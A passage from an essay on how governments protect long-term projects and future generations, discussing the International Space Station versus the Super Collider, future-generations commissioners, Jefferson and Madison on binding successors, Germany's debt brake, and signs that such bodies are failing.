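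The next day the House voted 280 to 150 to stop building the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, and Congress ended it that autumn after spending about $2 billion. Both the collider and the station were far over budget. The collider's supporters had looked for foreign partners but raised little money from them. Partners explain only part of the difference in outcome, though, because the collider's jobs were mostly in one state, while the station's contractors were all over the country.

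The one-vote margin also shows how little the 1988 agreement had achieved by itself. The situation changed when Russia joined later in 1993, because the station now gave Russian rocket engineers work that kept them from selling their skills to hostile governments. In 1994 the House voted 278 to 155 against another attempt to cancel the station.

The legal promise remained weak, because under the 1998 agreement on the International Space Station each partner pays only if its legislature provides the money, and any partner can leave with a year's notice. Dependence on each other's hardware did more to keep the United States and Russia in the project. Russian engines kept the station in orbit and American solar panels supplied much of the Russian side's power, so neither country could easily carry on alone. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, Russian capsules carried every crew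 until the shuttle flew again. President Bush kept the shuttle going until it had finished the station, partly to meet America's obligations to its partners. The two countries continued to run the station together after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Partners have not protected every project. In 1981 NASA cancelled its half of a two-spacecraft mission to study the Sun's poles, and Europe had to fly the other half alone. Europe was already building a spacecraft for Mars Sample Return when the White House proposed ending the mission. The United States could leave both missions without losing anything it was already using. This suggests that an agreement protects a project best once the partners depend on each other, so it offers little protection in the early years, when cancellation is most tempting.

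The station's model would also suit some long-term projects better than others. Several countries could share a thirty-year study of sealed farms, with each running a part of the experiment that the others needed. The same arrangement would be dangerous for asteroid defence, because if one country held the only telescope and another the only rocket, a quarrel could leave everyone unprotected. Spare telescopes and rockets would make the defence safer, even though they would also make it easier for each country to quit.

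### Whether anyone has the right

All these remedies give power over living voters to somebody they can't easily remove, whether a commissioner or a past parliament. One complaint is that people who don't exist yet, such as those of 2182, can't hold to account a commissioner who claims to speak for them.

The same is true of anyone who speaks for a baby. Courts appoint guardians for infants and check their decisions against the child's basic needs, without waiting for the child's opinion. That reply works where future people's interests are obvious, such as not being hit by an asteroid in 2182. It works less well for a Mars settlement, because some people expect one to save humanity and others expect it to put humanity in danger. John's later judges would help a little, but the judges of 2060 would be living people with their own interests, and some would have been alive in 2030.

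A related worry is that present factions will claim to speak for future people while pursuing their own aims. The political theorist Andrew Dobson suggested reserving seats in parliament for representatives of future generations, elected by and from environmental campaigners. González-Ricoy discusses this as a way of giving more power to people who may care more about the future. But campaigners also have views on today's taxes and energy, which future people might not share. In Wales the commissioner opposed the motorway on behalf of later generations, though its supporters could answer that those generations would use it too.

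Choosing members by lot makes capture harder, since no party picks them, but it shifts the risk to whoever chooses the experts and writes the briefing papers. A narrow mandate would probably protect better. González-Ricoy argues that we owe people not yet born enough to live decently, not equality with us. A body with that mandate could demand protection from catastrophes but would have little reason to take sides on most road projects.

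Binding later governments also limits their right to correct mistakes. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and that every law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that people who enjoy improvements made by the dead may owe something for them. His argument applies very well to a finished asteroid catalogue, but much less well to a half-built project whose purpose is out of date. The physicist Steven Weinberg, who had campaigned for the collider, said in 2007 that no important science had come out of the space station, which, if true, would mean the agreement protected the wrong project.

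Governments can reduce this danger by making a commitment hard to break but possible to change. In 2009 Germany put a limit on public borrowing into its constitution to protect later taxpayers. By the 2020s many economists thought the limit was also preventing investment that those taxpayers would need. In March 2025 parliament relaxed the limit for defence and created a €500 billion infrastructure fund. These changes needed a two-thirds majority, which the newly elected parliament would probably not have reached, so the outgoing one rushed them through. If the election had been held slightly earlier, the limit might have stayed as it was.

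Doing nothing can bind later people too, since a generation that doesn't catalogue asteroids may leave the next one too little time to deflect an impact. Commitments that are both very expensive and very long seem hardest to defend. A promise to spend $3 billion over thirty years on sealed farms would leave later governments nearly all their freedom, but a promise to spend $10 trillion on a city would take away much of it, based on guesses that those governments will be much better placed to make.

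### How to tell when a body or rule is failing

Official bodies often report how many of their recommendations the government accepted. Suppose a commissioner makes 40 recommendations, and ministers accept the 35 that call for training and reports but refuse the five that need money. The acceptance rate is 88 percent, but the budget has not changed. A more useful measure is what happened to spending on the recommendations that needed money over the next two budgets.

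Anyone can check whether a target is realistic by dividing the cost of meeting it by this year's funding. A $1.2 billion telescope funded at $40 million a year will take 30 years, even if the law sets an earlier date. For a dedicated fund, a growing balance is a warning sign if the work has stalled. Treaty failures tend to be harder to notice, as partners pay late or keep postponing the parts they promised.

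A new government that abolishes a body may be attacking it or just reorganizing. One way to tell is whether another office received the body's powers as well as its duties. Hungary kept a deputy for future generations but removed most of the powers that had made the commissioner troublesome. Leaving a post empty can have the same effect as abolishing it, with less publicity, as in Israel after 2006. If a body closes and, over the next few years, no blocked project goes ahead and no protected budget shrinks, the body had probably stopped mattering well before it closed.
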